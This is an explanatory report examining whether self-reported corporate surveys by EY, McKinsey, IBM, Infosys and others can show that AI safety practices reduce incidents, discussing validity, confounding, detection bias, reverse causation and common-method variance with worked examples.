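# Can self-reported surveys tell us whether AI safety practices work?

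## What these surveys ask and what they are used to prove

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) try to prevent harm by testing systems before release, limiting who may use them and monitoring them afterwards. Some also appoint a committee to approve risky uses. Consultancies, technology companies and academics survey managers about these safeguards, and some surveys also ask how many AI incidents the organisation has had or what the incidents cost. If organisations with more safeguards report fewer incidents, the safeguards may appear to work.

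These surveys collect self-reports, meaning people's answers about their own conduct or organisation, not AI models' descriptions of themselves. Psychologists and management researchers have argued for decades about what conclusions self-reports can support, and most of the tools for judging the AI surveys come from that research.

A hypothetical insurance company uses AI to sort claims. Its chief operating officer receives a questionnaire from a consultancy. One page lists ten safeguards, and she ticks the seven that the company has, including continuous monitoring. On the next page she reports that the company had three AI incidents last year. The consultancy collects the same two pages from 500 companies and finds that those with more ticks report fewer incidents.

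Each item on her list is a safety practice, or control, which is something an organisation does to prevent or limit harm from AI. The incidents are the outcome the practices are meant to change. Her company is a deployer, an organisation that uses AI systems in its work, usually ones that others built. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose models.

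The consultancy wants to know whether monitoring actually happens at the insurer. That monitoring is the construct, and the executive's tick is only her answer about it. Some constructs, such as incidents, look easy to count, but somebody has to decide whether a wrong letter to a customer, corrected the same day, belongs in the total. Others, like "good AI governance", can't be observed directly. For these, *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in the social sciences, cites Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's advice to validate indirectly, by checking that a measure correlates with things that theory connects to the construct and stays distinct from things that theory separates from it. A count of ticks should agree with an auditor's rating of the same company, and more closely than it agrees with the executive's general cheerfulness about the business.

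A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, here across the 500 companies. Zero means there is no such relationship. If the consultancy finds a correlation of −0.3, its square, 0.09, is the share of the variation in reported incidents that is linearly associated with the number of ticks, so plenty of companies will have both many safeguards and many incidents.

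Two properties of the answers, reliability and validity, matter throughout this report. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If the officer would tick seven boxes one day and five a few days later, with nothing changed at the company, her answers are unreliable. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. If the officer ticks seven boxes every time because she is counting policy documents on the company intranet, her answers are consistent but measure paperwork instead of the intended construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, explains that random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity.

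Validity also depends on how a score is interpreted and used, not on the test alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, takes this point from the psychometrician Samuel Messick. The officer's seven ticks may be good evidence of what she believes her company has, but they are weaker evidence of what it does, since a tick next to "monitoring" doesn't show whether anyone reads the alerts.

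### From the answers to a claim about effects

Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, treats validation as an argument, a chain of inferences that runs from a performance to a score and on to a decision. The consultancy's finding can take the same treatment. To get from 500 questionnaires to "these safeguards reduce incidents", a reader has to accept four premises:

1. Answers about practices track practices.
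2. Answers about outcomes track outcomes.
3. The correlation between the answers tracks the correlation between the things themselves.
4. That correlation reflects an effect of the practices on the outcomes.

An executive's answers about practices are wrong when she reports the policy instead of what staff do, or doesn't know what they do. Her answers about outcomes are wrong when nobody noticed an incident, or when nobody who noticed it told her. The correlation between the two sets of answers is misleading when the same thing distorts both, which methodologists call common-method variance. Even a correlation between real safeguards and real incidents may not be caused by the safeguards, for instance if the companies with the most safeguards also use AI for the least dangerous work.

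The third premise does not follow from the first two. Both sets of answers can be roughly right while their errors are correlated, and it would not take much of this to produce a correlation as modest as −0.3. The errors can also make safeguards look worse than they are. A company that installs monitoring will find incidents that a company without it misses, so a survey could show safeguards going with *more* incidents even where they prevent some.

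Research on preventive programmes has names for these steps. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* uses "construct validity" for the inference from a measure to the thing it represents, and "internal validity" for the inference from an observed association to a cause. The first two premises are claims of construct validity, and the fourth is a claim of internal validity. The standards also include external validity, which concerns whether an effect holds for other people and settings. The four premises don't cover this, and an effect among 500 insurers and retailers might not hold for a handful of frontier developers.

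People who publish surveys seldom lay out the argument this way. For example, the consultancy EY titled a 2025 press release about its survey of executives *Responsible AI governance boosts business performance*. By using the word "boosts", EY treats the fourth premise as settled.

### Opinion, practice and result

Some surveys about AI safety ask experts what companies should do, others ask organisations what they actually do, and a smaller group also ask what happened as a result. Much confusion comes from citing one kind as if it were another.

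In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran an influential survey of expert opinion on what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. GovAI invited 92 experts and received 51 responses, about half of them from people at such companies (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

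Most respondents supported nearly every practice. On average, 85.2% agreed somewhat or strongly with each one. Agreement reached 98% for several, including pre-deployment risk assessment, testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The least popular practice, notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, had an average score of 0.4, which is still on the side of agreement. Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly (1.54 on average) than academics (1.16).

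Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons. Respondents could favour third-party audits without agreeing on who audits what, or with what access. The answers were still useful for the survey's purpose, which was to find practices with broad support as a starting point for standards. They do not show whether any of the 50 practices had prevented harm.

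Companies later adopted many of these practices. Red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities now appear in many of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. But the effectiveness of these frameworks is uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Outsiders have done little to check whether developers comply with the frameworks, and no standardised external audit exists. Newer surveys of experts have not settled whether the practices work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured method for eliciting expert judgement, with 272 participants. They answered questions about what could go wrong and who should take responsibility, but the paper states that they were not asked which mitigations will work.

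Surveys of practice collect answers from organisations rather than experts. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 large organisations early in 2024. One top executive answered for each, someone who knew about its decisions on responsible AI, the usual industry name for work on safety, fairness, privacy and the like. The executives described their organisation's policies and processes, picked the AI risks relevant to it, and reported how far it had implemented particular measures against those risks. The researchers used the answers to compute two maturity scores out of 100, one for organisational arrangements and one for measures in operation. Of the organisations surveyed, 9% reached the top level for arrangements and 0.8% reached it for operation.

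Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between planning and execution. There may well be such a gap, but the scoring makes it look wider. Organisations earned 25, 50 or 75 points for partial progress on their arrangements. For operational measures, they earned 100 points if the executive called the measure fully operational and zero otherwise. A company one step short of the top on everything would therefore score 75 on the first scale and zero on the second. Neither score includes incidents or losses. The study can describe what executives say is in place, but Reuel and colleagues caution that even these reports may be affected by social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good.

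Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying outcomes in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 18 people who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed another 86, and compared the results with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. They found that developers were highly aware of safety concerns but that their practices were often inadequate, especially when they chose a model. The comparison with the database can reveal hazards that developers overlook, but it cannot show whether the more careful developers had fewer incidents, because the cases are not linked to the people surveyed. The survey also measured practices on a scale from "I don't do this at all" to "I prioritise this as a critical task", so a single answer had to cover both what a developer does and how much it matters to them.

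Only surveys that cover both practices and results are relevant to whether the practices work. The insurer's two-page questionnaire is one example, and the prominent ones are surveys by EY, McKinsey and IBM.

### What surveys measure well

Surveys are still useful for some questions. In *How to Run Surveys*, the economist Stantcheva (2023) points out that researchers once relied on surveys for facts such as income and unemployment, but can now often use good administrative data instead. Surveys remain essential for studying perceptions, knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and reasoning, which other kinds of data don't show. A regulator who wants to know whether managers have heard of a new AI law, or intend to buy monitoring software next year, should ask them.

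Self-reports can even outperform measures that look more objective. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study in low-income French schools, found that questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did, contrary to what researchers had expected. The questionnaire teachers filled in about their students correlated most strongly with behaviour and school results. But students have long experience of their own temperament and teachers see it daily, whereas an executive has no such familiarity with last year's AI failures across a company of several thousand people.

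### What research on responsible AI consists of

People can report how aware they are of ethical issues in AI, and that awareness has risen. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but in later studies most had. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives stronger evidence than comparing two surveys with different samples, as some of the other studies do.

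Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three studies observed practitioners as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments.

This imbalance is partly due to how Deng and colleagues chose the studies. They left out papers that test a tool without involving practitioners, which would rule out a laboratory trial of whether a filter blocks dangerous requests. Such evidence exists and is important, but it doesn't establish the claim at issue in the insurer's questionnaire, that a working company with the filter, the committee and the monitoring suffers less harm than it would without them. The literature on how companies behave consists mostly of practitioners' own accounts.

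Those accounts give reasons to doubt that a ticked box means much. More than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise for it. In a 2023 study that the review describes, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to justify their model. An executive at such a company could truthfully tick "fairness testing". Deng and colleagues also see signs of what legal scholars call symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but don't change its conduct. They want researchers to stop cataloguing familiar problems and start testing interventions in the field, and they single out frontier developers as needing their own study.

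## What current AI surveys would show if every answer were true

If every executive who filled in one of these questionnaires were honest and well informed, they would tick a safeguard only if staff operated it, and they would report every incident and loss their company knew about. The first three premises behind the claim that safeguards reduce incidents would then hold, except that incidents nobody noticed would go unreported. The fourth premise, that the association between safeguards and incidents reflects an effect of the safeguards, would still need support.

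### What the surveys asked and found

In summer 2025 EY surveyed 975 senior executives anonymously online. All had some responsibility for AI and worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The survey asked about ten measures, from published principles to independent audits, and companies had adopted seven on average. According to EY's *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), respondents whose companies monitor AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings.

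EY's "34% more likely" compares the share of companies reporting better revenue growth among those with real-time monitoring and those without it. Among all respondents, 54% reported better revenue growth. If three-quarters of the companies had monitoring, the shares would be about 58% with it and 43% without it, so better growth would also be common among companies without monitoring.

In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies that had defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks than companies that hadn't. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks reported having an average of 4.5 out of 10 "correct controls", compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less.

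McKinsey, another consultancy, surveyed more than 750 leaders in 38 countries for *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Of the companies that had invested in responsible AI, 22% credited the investment with fewer AI incidents, 42% with efficiency and lower costs, and 34% with consumer trust. The 22% is based on executives' own judgments about cause, not on a comparison between companies. An executive may know exactly how many incidents her company had before and after the investment, but she can't know how many it would have had without it.

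For IBM's annual report on data breaches, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at companies that have had one. The 2026 edition covers 602 companies. About one in five had a breach that targeted an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). IBM also surveyed 2,000 chief information officers and similar executives. Its headline result was that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents than those that rely on manual governance (IBM, 2026).

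For its report *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, the technology company Infosys surveyed 1,500 executives and scored their companies against its own standard. The 25 companies that fully met the standard reported 39% lower losses. Jamf (2026), which sells software for managing Apple devices, asked 687 IT and security leaders among its customers about AI incidents and how deeply their organisations used AI.

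The organisations behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the breach study, notes that IBM sells the kind of security products its findings favour, but that this doesn't make the data wrong. A bigger problem in comparing the surveys is that they report very different rates of AI incidents.

| Survey | What counted | Share of organisations affected |
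|---|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | Financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |
| Infosys | At least one problematic AI incident in two years | 95% |
| Jamf, 2026 | AI-related security incident or unexpected AI cost in a year | 22% |
| IBM and Ponemon, 2026 | Security incident involving an AI model or application, among breached companies | 21% |
| McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) | AI-related incident | About 8% |

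All of these figures could be true, because the surveyors counted different things. The most common harms in EY's survey were non-compliance with AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals. In Jamf's survey, about three-quarters of the organisations with an "incident" had received an unexpectedly large bill for AI services, sometimes along with a security problem. Access controls might well stop an intruder but do nothing for a company's sustainability goals, so a finding about "incidents" in one survey does not carry over to another.

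### A figure without its comparison group

IBM found that 92% of companies with an AI incident lacked access controls. This supports the conclusion that missing controls let the attackers in only if similar companies without an incident were less likely to lack them. If nearly all of those companies lacked the controls too, the 92% mostly reflects how uncommon the controls are across the industry.

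The table below puts IBM's figure beside two hypothetical comparison groups.

| Group of 100 companies | Lacked access controls | Had access controls | Odds of lacking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an AI incident (IBM's 92%) | 92 | 8 | 11.5 |
| No AI incident, if 60% lack controls | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| No AI incident, if 90% lack controls | 90 | 10 | 9 |

The odds are the number of companies that lacked controls divided by the number that had them. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and it equals 1 when there is no association. The group in which 92% lacked controls has odds of 11.5. Compared with the 60% group, its odds ratio is 11.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 7.7, which is a strong association. Compared with the 90% group, it is 11.5 ÷ 9, or about 1.3, which is close to no association.

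IBM does publish something close to a comparison figure. Only 40% of the 602 companies in the study applied access controls to AI models and data, so about 361 did not. This count includes companies that had AI incidents. About 126 companies had an AI incident, and 92% of them, or 116, lacked access controls. Subtracting these leaves about 245 companies without controls among the 476 that had no AI incident, or 51%. The odds ratio is then about 11.

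That large number deserves some weight, but it depends on only about ten companies that had proper controls and still suffered an AI incident. The calculation also assumes that "proper AI access controls" in one result means the same as "access controls" in the other. A company whose AI system has just been breached is unlikely to describe its controls as proper, even if a competitor that avoided a breach has the same ones.

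IBM's study includes only companies that had a breach, so it gives no figure for companies that had none. Choosing cases by what happened to them is called selection on the outcome. It affects the comparison group here as well, because the 476 companies without an AI incident all suffered some other breach.

Studying only breached companies can create an association where none exists. Suppose half of 1,000 companies have AI access controls, but the controls are useless, so 50 companies in each half suffer an AI breach. The companies with controls also tend to be large and attractive to ordinary hackers. Of the 450 remaining companies in each half, 180 of those with controls suffer some other breach, compared with 90 of those without. A researcher who studies only the breached companies will find that half of the AI victims lacked controls, compared with a third of the other victims. The odds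 ratio is 2, although the controls did nothing. Different assumptions could bias the result in the opposite direction, and without data on the unbreached companies, nobody can tell which assumptions apply.

IBM acknowledges much of this. The previous year's edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), warns that the sampling was not scientific, that margins of error therefore can't be applied, and that the sample probably leans towards companies with mature security programmes. That edition reported that 97% of companies with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. The fall to 92% in the next edition is not a sign of progress, because the researchers recruit a different sample each year.

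### Incidents that nobody finds

Monitoring can make a safer company look worse because it finds incidents that would otherwise be missed. Suppose two companies are the same size. One monitors its AI systems, has 10 incidents in a year and finds 8 of them. The other does no monitoring, has 20 incidents and finds 4. If their executives truthfully report the incidents they know about, the safer company will appear twice as dangerous as the other.

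This is detection bias. Monitoring halved the number of incidents but quadrupled the share that were detected, so the company that used it reported twice as many as its neighbour. In this example, monitoring would have to prevent more than three-quarters of all incidents before that company reported fewer.

The 80% and 20% are invented, but there is good evidence that companies miss many security incidents. In IBM's 2025 breach study, the victims' own security teams and tools discovered only half of the breaches, up from a third two years earlier. Outsiders or the attackers revealed the rest. The study covers only breaches that somebody eventually discovered. In addition, 11% of the companies were unsure whether they had suffered a security incident involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval.

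In a 2026 survey by the security company Kiteworks, about a third of organisations said they had found no employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive data. Smart Industry's *AI 'governance gap' persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* (2026) reports that Kiteworks thinks many of these organisations probably can't detect such use. An executive at one of them would truthfully answer that it had found none, even if employees were using the tools.

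IBM's survey of technology chiefs, *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), reports an average of 54 incidents a year per organisation. An incident is an unintended or harmful event involving an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help) that a person had to correct. The same organisations expect to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than now, which implies about 1,200 today. IBM says each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. The average organisation would therefore need to correct its agents only about once a week, out of well over 100,000 decisions a day. Staff probably correct most mistakes without telling the chief information officer, so the number she reports depends on how her organisation keeps records, although it is possible that the agents are that reliable.

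Better detection can also lower the average cost per incident without making a company safer. Suppose a company knows of two AI failures that cost $400,000 each. It then installs monitoring and discovers eight small failures that cost $10,000 each. Its average cost per incident falls from $400,000 to $88,000. Infosys describes its 39% as lower financial losses in the report's summary, lower costs per incident in the body, and lower incident costs per AI initiative in its *Responsible AI Radar* (2025). If the 39% is a drop in cost per incident, better detection alone could produce it.

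When a survey counts incidents, though, detection bias usually makes safeguards look less effective than they are. It can't explain why EY and IBM found fewer problems at companies with more controls, and it may have hidden part of a real benefit. It also matters less for large losses, because companies generally notice when they lose $10 million.

### Companies that use more AI

An insurer that uses more AI systems has more chances for something to go wrong and more reason to install safeguards. The amount of AI a company uses, its exposure, is therefore a potential confounder, meaning it may influence both the practice and the outcome and so create or hide an association between them.

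In Jamf's survey, 27.1% of organisations that had integrated AI deeply into their work reported an incident in the past year, against 19.4% of those still exploring it. Jamf attributes this to a "visibility gap" that widens as organisations adopt AI faster than they acquire the tools and policies to govern it. That may be right, but a simpler explanation could also account for the difference, since organisations that use more AI have more AI that can fail and bigger bills to pay.

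The evidence for Jamf's "40% increase in incident rate" is weaker than the figure suggests. Only about 70 organisations were in the deeply integrated group, and about 19 of them had an incident. If the respondents were a random sample, which they were not, the true difference could be anything from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 20 points in the direction Jamf reports. Organisations that had not started exploring AI had an incident rate of 21.7%, higher than the explorers. Their employees may have been using AI without permission, or their suppliers may have added it to existing software, so the official stage of adoption is only a rough measure of exposure.

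Even so, it would be surprising if exposure made no difference, and it can reverse a result completely. In this invented example a safeguard cuts the risk of an incident by a quarter for every kind of company:

| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 120 of 400 have an incident (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Light AI users | 6 of 100 (6%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| All companies | 126 of 500 (25%) | 72 of 500 (14%) |

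A survey that published only the bottom row would make the safeguard appear to nearly double the risk, because most companies with the safeguard are heavy AI users, which have more incidents with or without it. If companies with the safeguard tended to use less AI, the bias would instead make it look more effective than it is.

Infosys found a pattern of this sort in its own data. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had losses 16% higher than companies with smaller teams. Infosys explains this by noting that large teams tend to belong to large companies, which run more AI projects, and that large teams detect more of what goes wrong. The number of projects alone might account for the result. Companies with large teams ran 24% more projects than those with medium-sized teams and about 50% more than those with the smallest, so their losses per project were roughly 6%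 to 23% lower.

These are sensible explanations, but Infosys offers them only for the unwelcome result. It presents the 39% lower losses of the 25 companies it rated best under the heading "Doing responsible AI well reduces incident costs and damage severity". Those companies could also differ from the rest in size, in what they use AI for, or in how they count incidents. With only 25 companies, a few unusual cases could change the average substantially. The average company in the survey lost about $800,000 over two years. If the 39% applies to that figure, one additional loss of about $8 million among the 25 would eliminate the difference.

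IBM's survey of technology chiefs does the most to account for exposure, because it compares incidents with the number of agents. IBM reports that incidents rise in proportion to the number of agents where governance is weak, while incident rates stay fairly flat where it is strong. This is better evidence than a comparison of totals because it removes the most obvious effect of scale. It does not account for differences in what the agents do, though, and a thousand agents that sort emails present less danger than ten that approve payments.

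The rest of IBM's results suggest that its groups differ in many ways besides governance. Organisations with built-in control run 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance and have operating margins 18% higher. If they also have 25% fewer total incidents than that group, their incident rate per agent is about one twenty-first as high. Safeguards alone seem unlikely to account for a 95% lower rate. These organisations may be better run, or they may count thousands of small, harmless programs as agents. IBM titles one section "Governance maturity determines how safely AI scales", but warns readers on the methods page near the end not to take the associations as proof of direct causality.

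General competence is probably the hardest confounder to remove, since well-run companies do many things well at once. IBM's 2025 breach study compared the cost of breaches at companies with and without various practices, one practice at a time. Twenty-one practices were associated with cheaper breaches, including AI governance policies ($147,097 cheaper) and appointing a chief information security officer ($113,840 cheaper). The 21 reductions add up to about $3.8 million, against IBM's baseline average of $4.88 million. A company that adopted all 21 practices could hardly expect a breach to cost it a fifth of the average. Much of the apparent saving must come from counting the same companies again under each practice they have.

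### Controls that came after the result

Companies often buy safeguards because something has gone wrong. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that 64% of companies in the 2026 breach study planned to increase security spending after their breach, and more than half planned to invest in AI security and governance tools.

Suppose the insurer's claims system makes a series of wrong payments in March, so the board has monitoring in place by June. In the December questionnaire, the chief operating officer truthfully reports both the monitoring and the incidents. If enough companies have the same history, the survey will show more incidents at companies with monitoring because of reverse causation, meaning that the incidents led to the monitoring.

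In Infosys's survey, companies with higher scores for responsible AI had typically experienced five or more types of AI incident, against three or fewer for companies with lower scores. Infosys concludes that companies improve by learning from incidents, and that the very best then avoid further ones. This explanation is plausible, but the survey compares different companies at different stages and doesn't follow any company from one stage to the next.

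When surveys measure financial outcomes, reverse causation can make safeguards look good. McKinsey's newer survey, of about 500 organisations in the winter of 2025–26, found that those investing $25 million or more in responsible AI were far more likely to gain materially from AI, including an effect of more than 5% on operating profit. McKinsey concludes that the investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". But few small companies can spend $25 million on responsible AI, and a company already earning well from AI can afford a bigger governance team. The same applies to EY's finding that monitoring is associated with revenue growth.

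Asking when each safeguard began and when each incident happened would help show which came first. It wouldn't remove the other confounders, because a well-run company may both adopt safeguards early and be less prone to incidents for other reasons. Repeating a survey every year doesn't solve the problem either if the participants change each time, as they do in the breach study.

### How much the graded pattern is worth

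EY interprets its results more cautiously than its headlines suggest. It describes a "symbiotic relationship" in which responsible AI and business performance help each other. It suggests that clear commitments may reassure anxious employees and win customers' loyalty, and that good governance may prevent expensive failures. These mechanisms are reasonable, but if the relationship runs in both directions, the 34% combines both effects, and a company that installs monitoring should expect less than the full amount.

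EY's finding about losses is stronger evidence than its finding about revenue. The companies with the largest losses had the fewest correct controls (4.5 against 6.4), as one would expect if controls limit losses. Epidemiologists look for a similar pattern, called a dose-response relationship, when testing whether an exposure causes a disease.

EY found its pattern even though several of the biases above would also tend to produce the opposite result. Large companies can lose more money and probably have more controls, so size alone should have led to more controls among the companies with big losses. Buying safeguards after a disaster should have done the same. Better detection would have had a similar but weaker effect, since losses of this size are hard to miss.

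The main rival explanation is that some companies are better managed, or use AI for less dangerous work. Good management comes in degrees, so it would produce a graded pattern just as controls would. Industry may also play a part. EY found that 74% of technology, media and telecommunications companies had a committee overseeing responsible AI, against 61% of companies in other industries, and an AI mistake may cost a media company less than it costs a bank. EY offers a third explanation, that executives don't know which controls fit which risks.

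The pattern would need to meet three more conditions to be good evidence that the controls had an effect. Companies with losses between $1 million and $10 million should fall between the other two groups. The difference should remain among companies in the same industry that use similar amounts of AI for similar purposes. The controls should also have been in place before the losses occurred.

The most revealing check would be whether companies with a given control have fewer of the harms it is meant to prevent. If bias testing works, companies that do it should have fewer losses from biased outputs but about the same losses from missed sustainability goals as other companies. If they have fewer losses of every kind, good management is the more likely explanation. EY asked about specific controls and specific harms, so it could make this comparison with its existing data.

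## Common-method variance: how a shared questionnaire distorts correlations

Suppose safeguards make no difference to incidents at any of the 500 companies in the consultancy's survey. Companies that report more safeguards could still report fewer incidents. Some executives think well of their companies, so they tick a few extra safeguards on the questionnaire and forget an incident or two. Others are harder on their companies and do the reverse.

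Common-method variance is variation that two sets of answers share because researchers collected them the same way, here from the same person on the same form. Common-method bias is the resulting error in an estimated relationship, which can push the estimate up or down.

Random error has a different effect. If an executive misreads a line on the first page and miscounts on the second, the two slips are unrelated. Across 500 companies, slips like these pull the correlation towards zero. The business scholar Phil Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, calls random error noise and systematic error bias. With enough data a researcher may detect a signal through noise, but more data doesn't reduce bias. If generous executives alone produce a correlation of −0.24, a survey of 5,000 companies will only estimate −0.24 more precisely.

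### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to see how much of a correlation comes from the method. A researcher measures at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and sets out all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. ("Trait" is the psychologists' word for the construct.)

EY's survey linked real-time monitoring to revenue growth, both as reported by executives. Suppose an outside analyst visited the same companies and rated them on both as well. The matrix might look like this, with invented numbers:

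| | Monitoring (executive) | Growth (executive) | Monitoring (analyst) | Growth (analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (executive) | 0.65 | | | |
| Growth (executive) | 0.32 | 0.65 | | |
| Monitoring (analyst) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.65 | |
| Growth (analyst) | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The diagonal holds each measure's reliability. The two correlations of 0.41 measure how far the executive and the analyst agree about the same thing. Campbell and Fiske wanted this agreement to be high, and higher than the correlation between different things measured in the same way, which is 0.32 here. These measures narrowly pass that test.

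Monitoring and growth correlate at 0.32 when one person reports both, but at only 0.08 when the executive reports one and the analyst reports the other. The constructs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the shared method. A survey that asks only executives fills in only the top left corner of the matrix, so its readers can't compare the 0.32 with the 0.08.

The reliabilities of 0.65 can mislead too, because an executive's steady optimism isn't random error, so it counts towards reliability. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023), a review of the subject, gives an example with the same numbers. If 65% of the variation in a set of questions looks systematic, and 24 percentage points of that come from the method, only 41% reflects the construct.

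### From the shares to the observed correlation

Those two shares are averages from seven analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues collected. The analyses used matrices like this one to split the variation in measures into its sources. On average, 41% of the variation came from the construct, 24% from the method and about a third from random error. The method's share ranged from 18% to 32% across the analyses.

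In *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), a panel discussion, the psychologist Charles Lance shows how such shares translate into a correlation. Each answer is a sum of three parts. With every part put on the same scale, an executive's answer about monitoring is

√0.41 × actual monitoring + √0.24 × method factor + random error

The method factor is whatever the shared method adds, such as her generosity towards the company. We take square roots because the shares are fractions of variance, which is measured in squared units. Her answer about growth has the same form, with actual growth in place of actual monitoring.

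To get the correlation, multiply the two answers together and average the result over all companies. Every product that includes a random error averages to zero. So do the products of a construct and a method factor, provided that executives' generosity is unrelated to how much monitoring or growth their companies really have. Two products remain:

observed correlation = (construct share × true correlation) + (method share × correlation between the method factors)

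The last term is 0.24 × 1 if the same factor affects both answers equally, and zero if the answers come from two people whose biases are unrelated.

| True correlation | Observed, one questionnaire | Observed, two unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Sharing a questionnaire adds 0.24 to the observed correlation, whatever the true correlation is. It also loses 59% of the true correlation, because only 41% of the variance in each measure reflects its construct. The two errors cancel when the true correlation is about 0.41 (0.24 ÷ 0.59), so the questionnaire overstates weaker relationships and understates stronger ones. Using two unrelated sources removes the inflation but not the loss, so the figures in the right-hand column are too low except where the true correlation is zero.

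The distortion varies a good deal around these averages, depending on the kind of question. In *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003), Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues ran the same calculation with separate estimates for different kinds of measure, and with method factors that were only partly correlated. Two unrelated attitudes would appear to correlate at 0.23, but two unrelated measures of job performance or satisfaction at only 0.07.

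One of the seven analyses in the newer review studied organisations rather than individuals, so it is the closest to the AI surveys. It covered 164 manufacturing plants, each described by its manager, superintendent and research coordinator. The method accounted for 25% of the variation in their answers about product quality and 20% for product image, but only 4% for price, presumably because it is harder to give an overly generous answer about price. By the same reasoning, a question about whether a company "governs AI effectively" should carry more method variance than one about whether it has paid for an external audit.

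### When the outcome is something bad

Incidents are undesirable, so an executive who rates the company generously reports more safeguards and *fewer* incidents. The method factor then raises one answer and lowers the other, and the last term of the formula becomes −0.24. Even if safeguards and incidents were unrelated, the survey answers would correlate at −0.24, and the safeguards would appear to prevent incidents. In a survey of 500 companies, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.09, so this result would easily pass the usual test of statistical significance.

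On these assumptions, the consultancy's −0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.15. An observed correlation could even have the wrong sign. If companies with more safeguards really had more incidents, say because they use more AI, a true correlation of +0.3 would show up as −0.12.

A method factor can also push both answers in the same direction. A chief operating officer who telephones six departments before filling in the form might learn of, and report, more safeguards and more incidents than a less diligent counterpart elsewhere. If diligence were the only method factor, with the same 24% share, it would add 0.24 to the correlation instead of subtracting it. A true correlation of −0.5, which would be an excellent result for the safeguards, would then come out at about +0.04. The direction of the error therefore depends on how respondents arrived at their answers, and can't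 be determined just from knowing that all the data came from one questionnaire.

### What the respondent does

The most troublesome source of common-method variance in the AI surveys is probably what psychologists call an implicit theory, a belief people already hold about which things go together. The insurer's chief operating officer believes that monitoring prevents incidents. She isn't sure whether the claims system was monitored all last year, but she can't recall any serious trouble with it, so she assumes it was. Her answer about monitoring is then based partly on the hypothesis that the consultancy wants to test.

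The wish to be consistent has a similar effect. A respondent who has ticked seven safeguards out of ten may feel that a long list of incidents on the next page would look odd. According to the 2003 review by Podsakoff and colleagues, this is a particular risk when people have to describe the past, as they do when asked about last year's incidents.

Other sources have less to do with the subject of the survey. People give more lenient ratings to those they like, and an executive may like the team that runs AI governance, or may have appointed it. Some people are cheerful by temperament, and others have just had good news. Like social desirability, any of these could lead a respondent to report more controls and fewer incidents.

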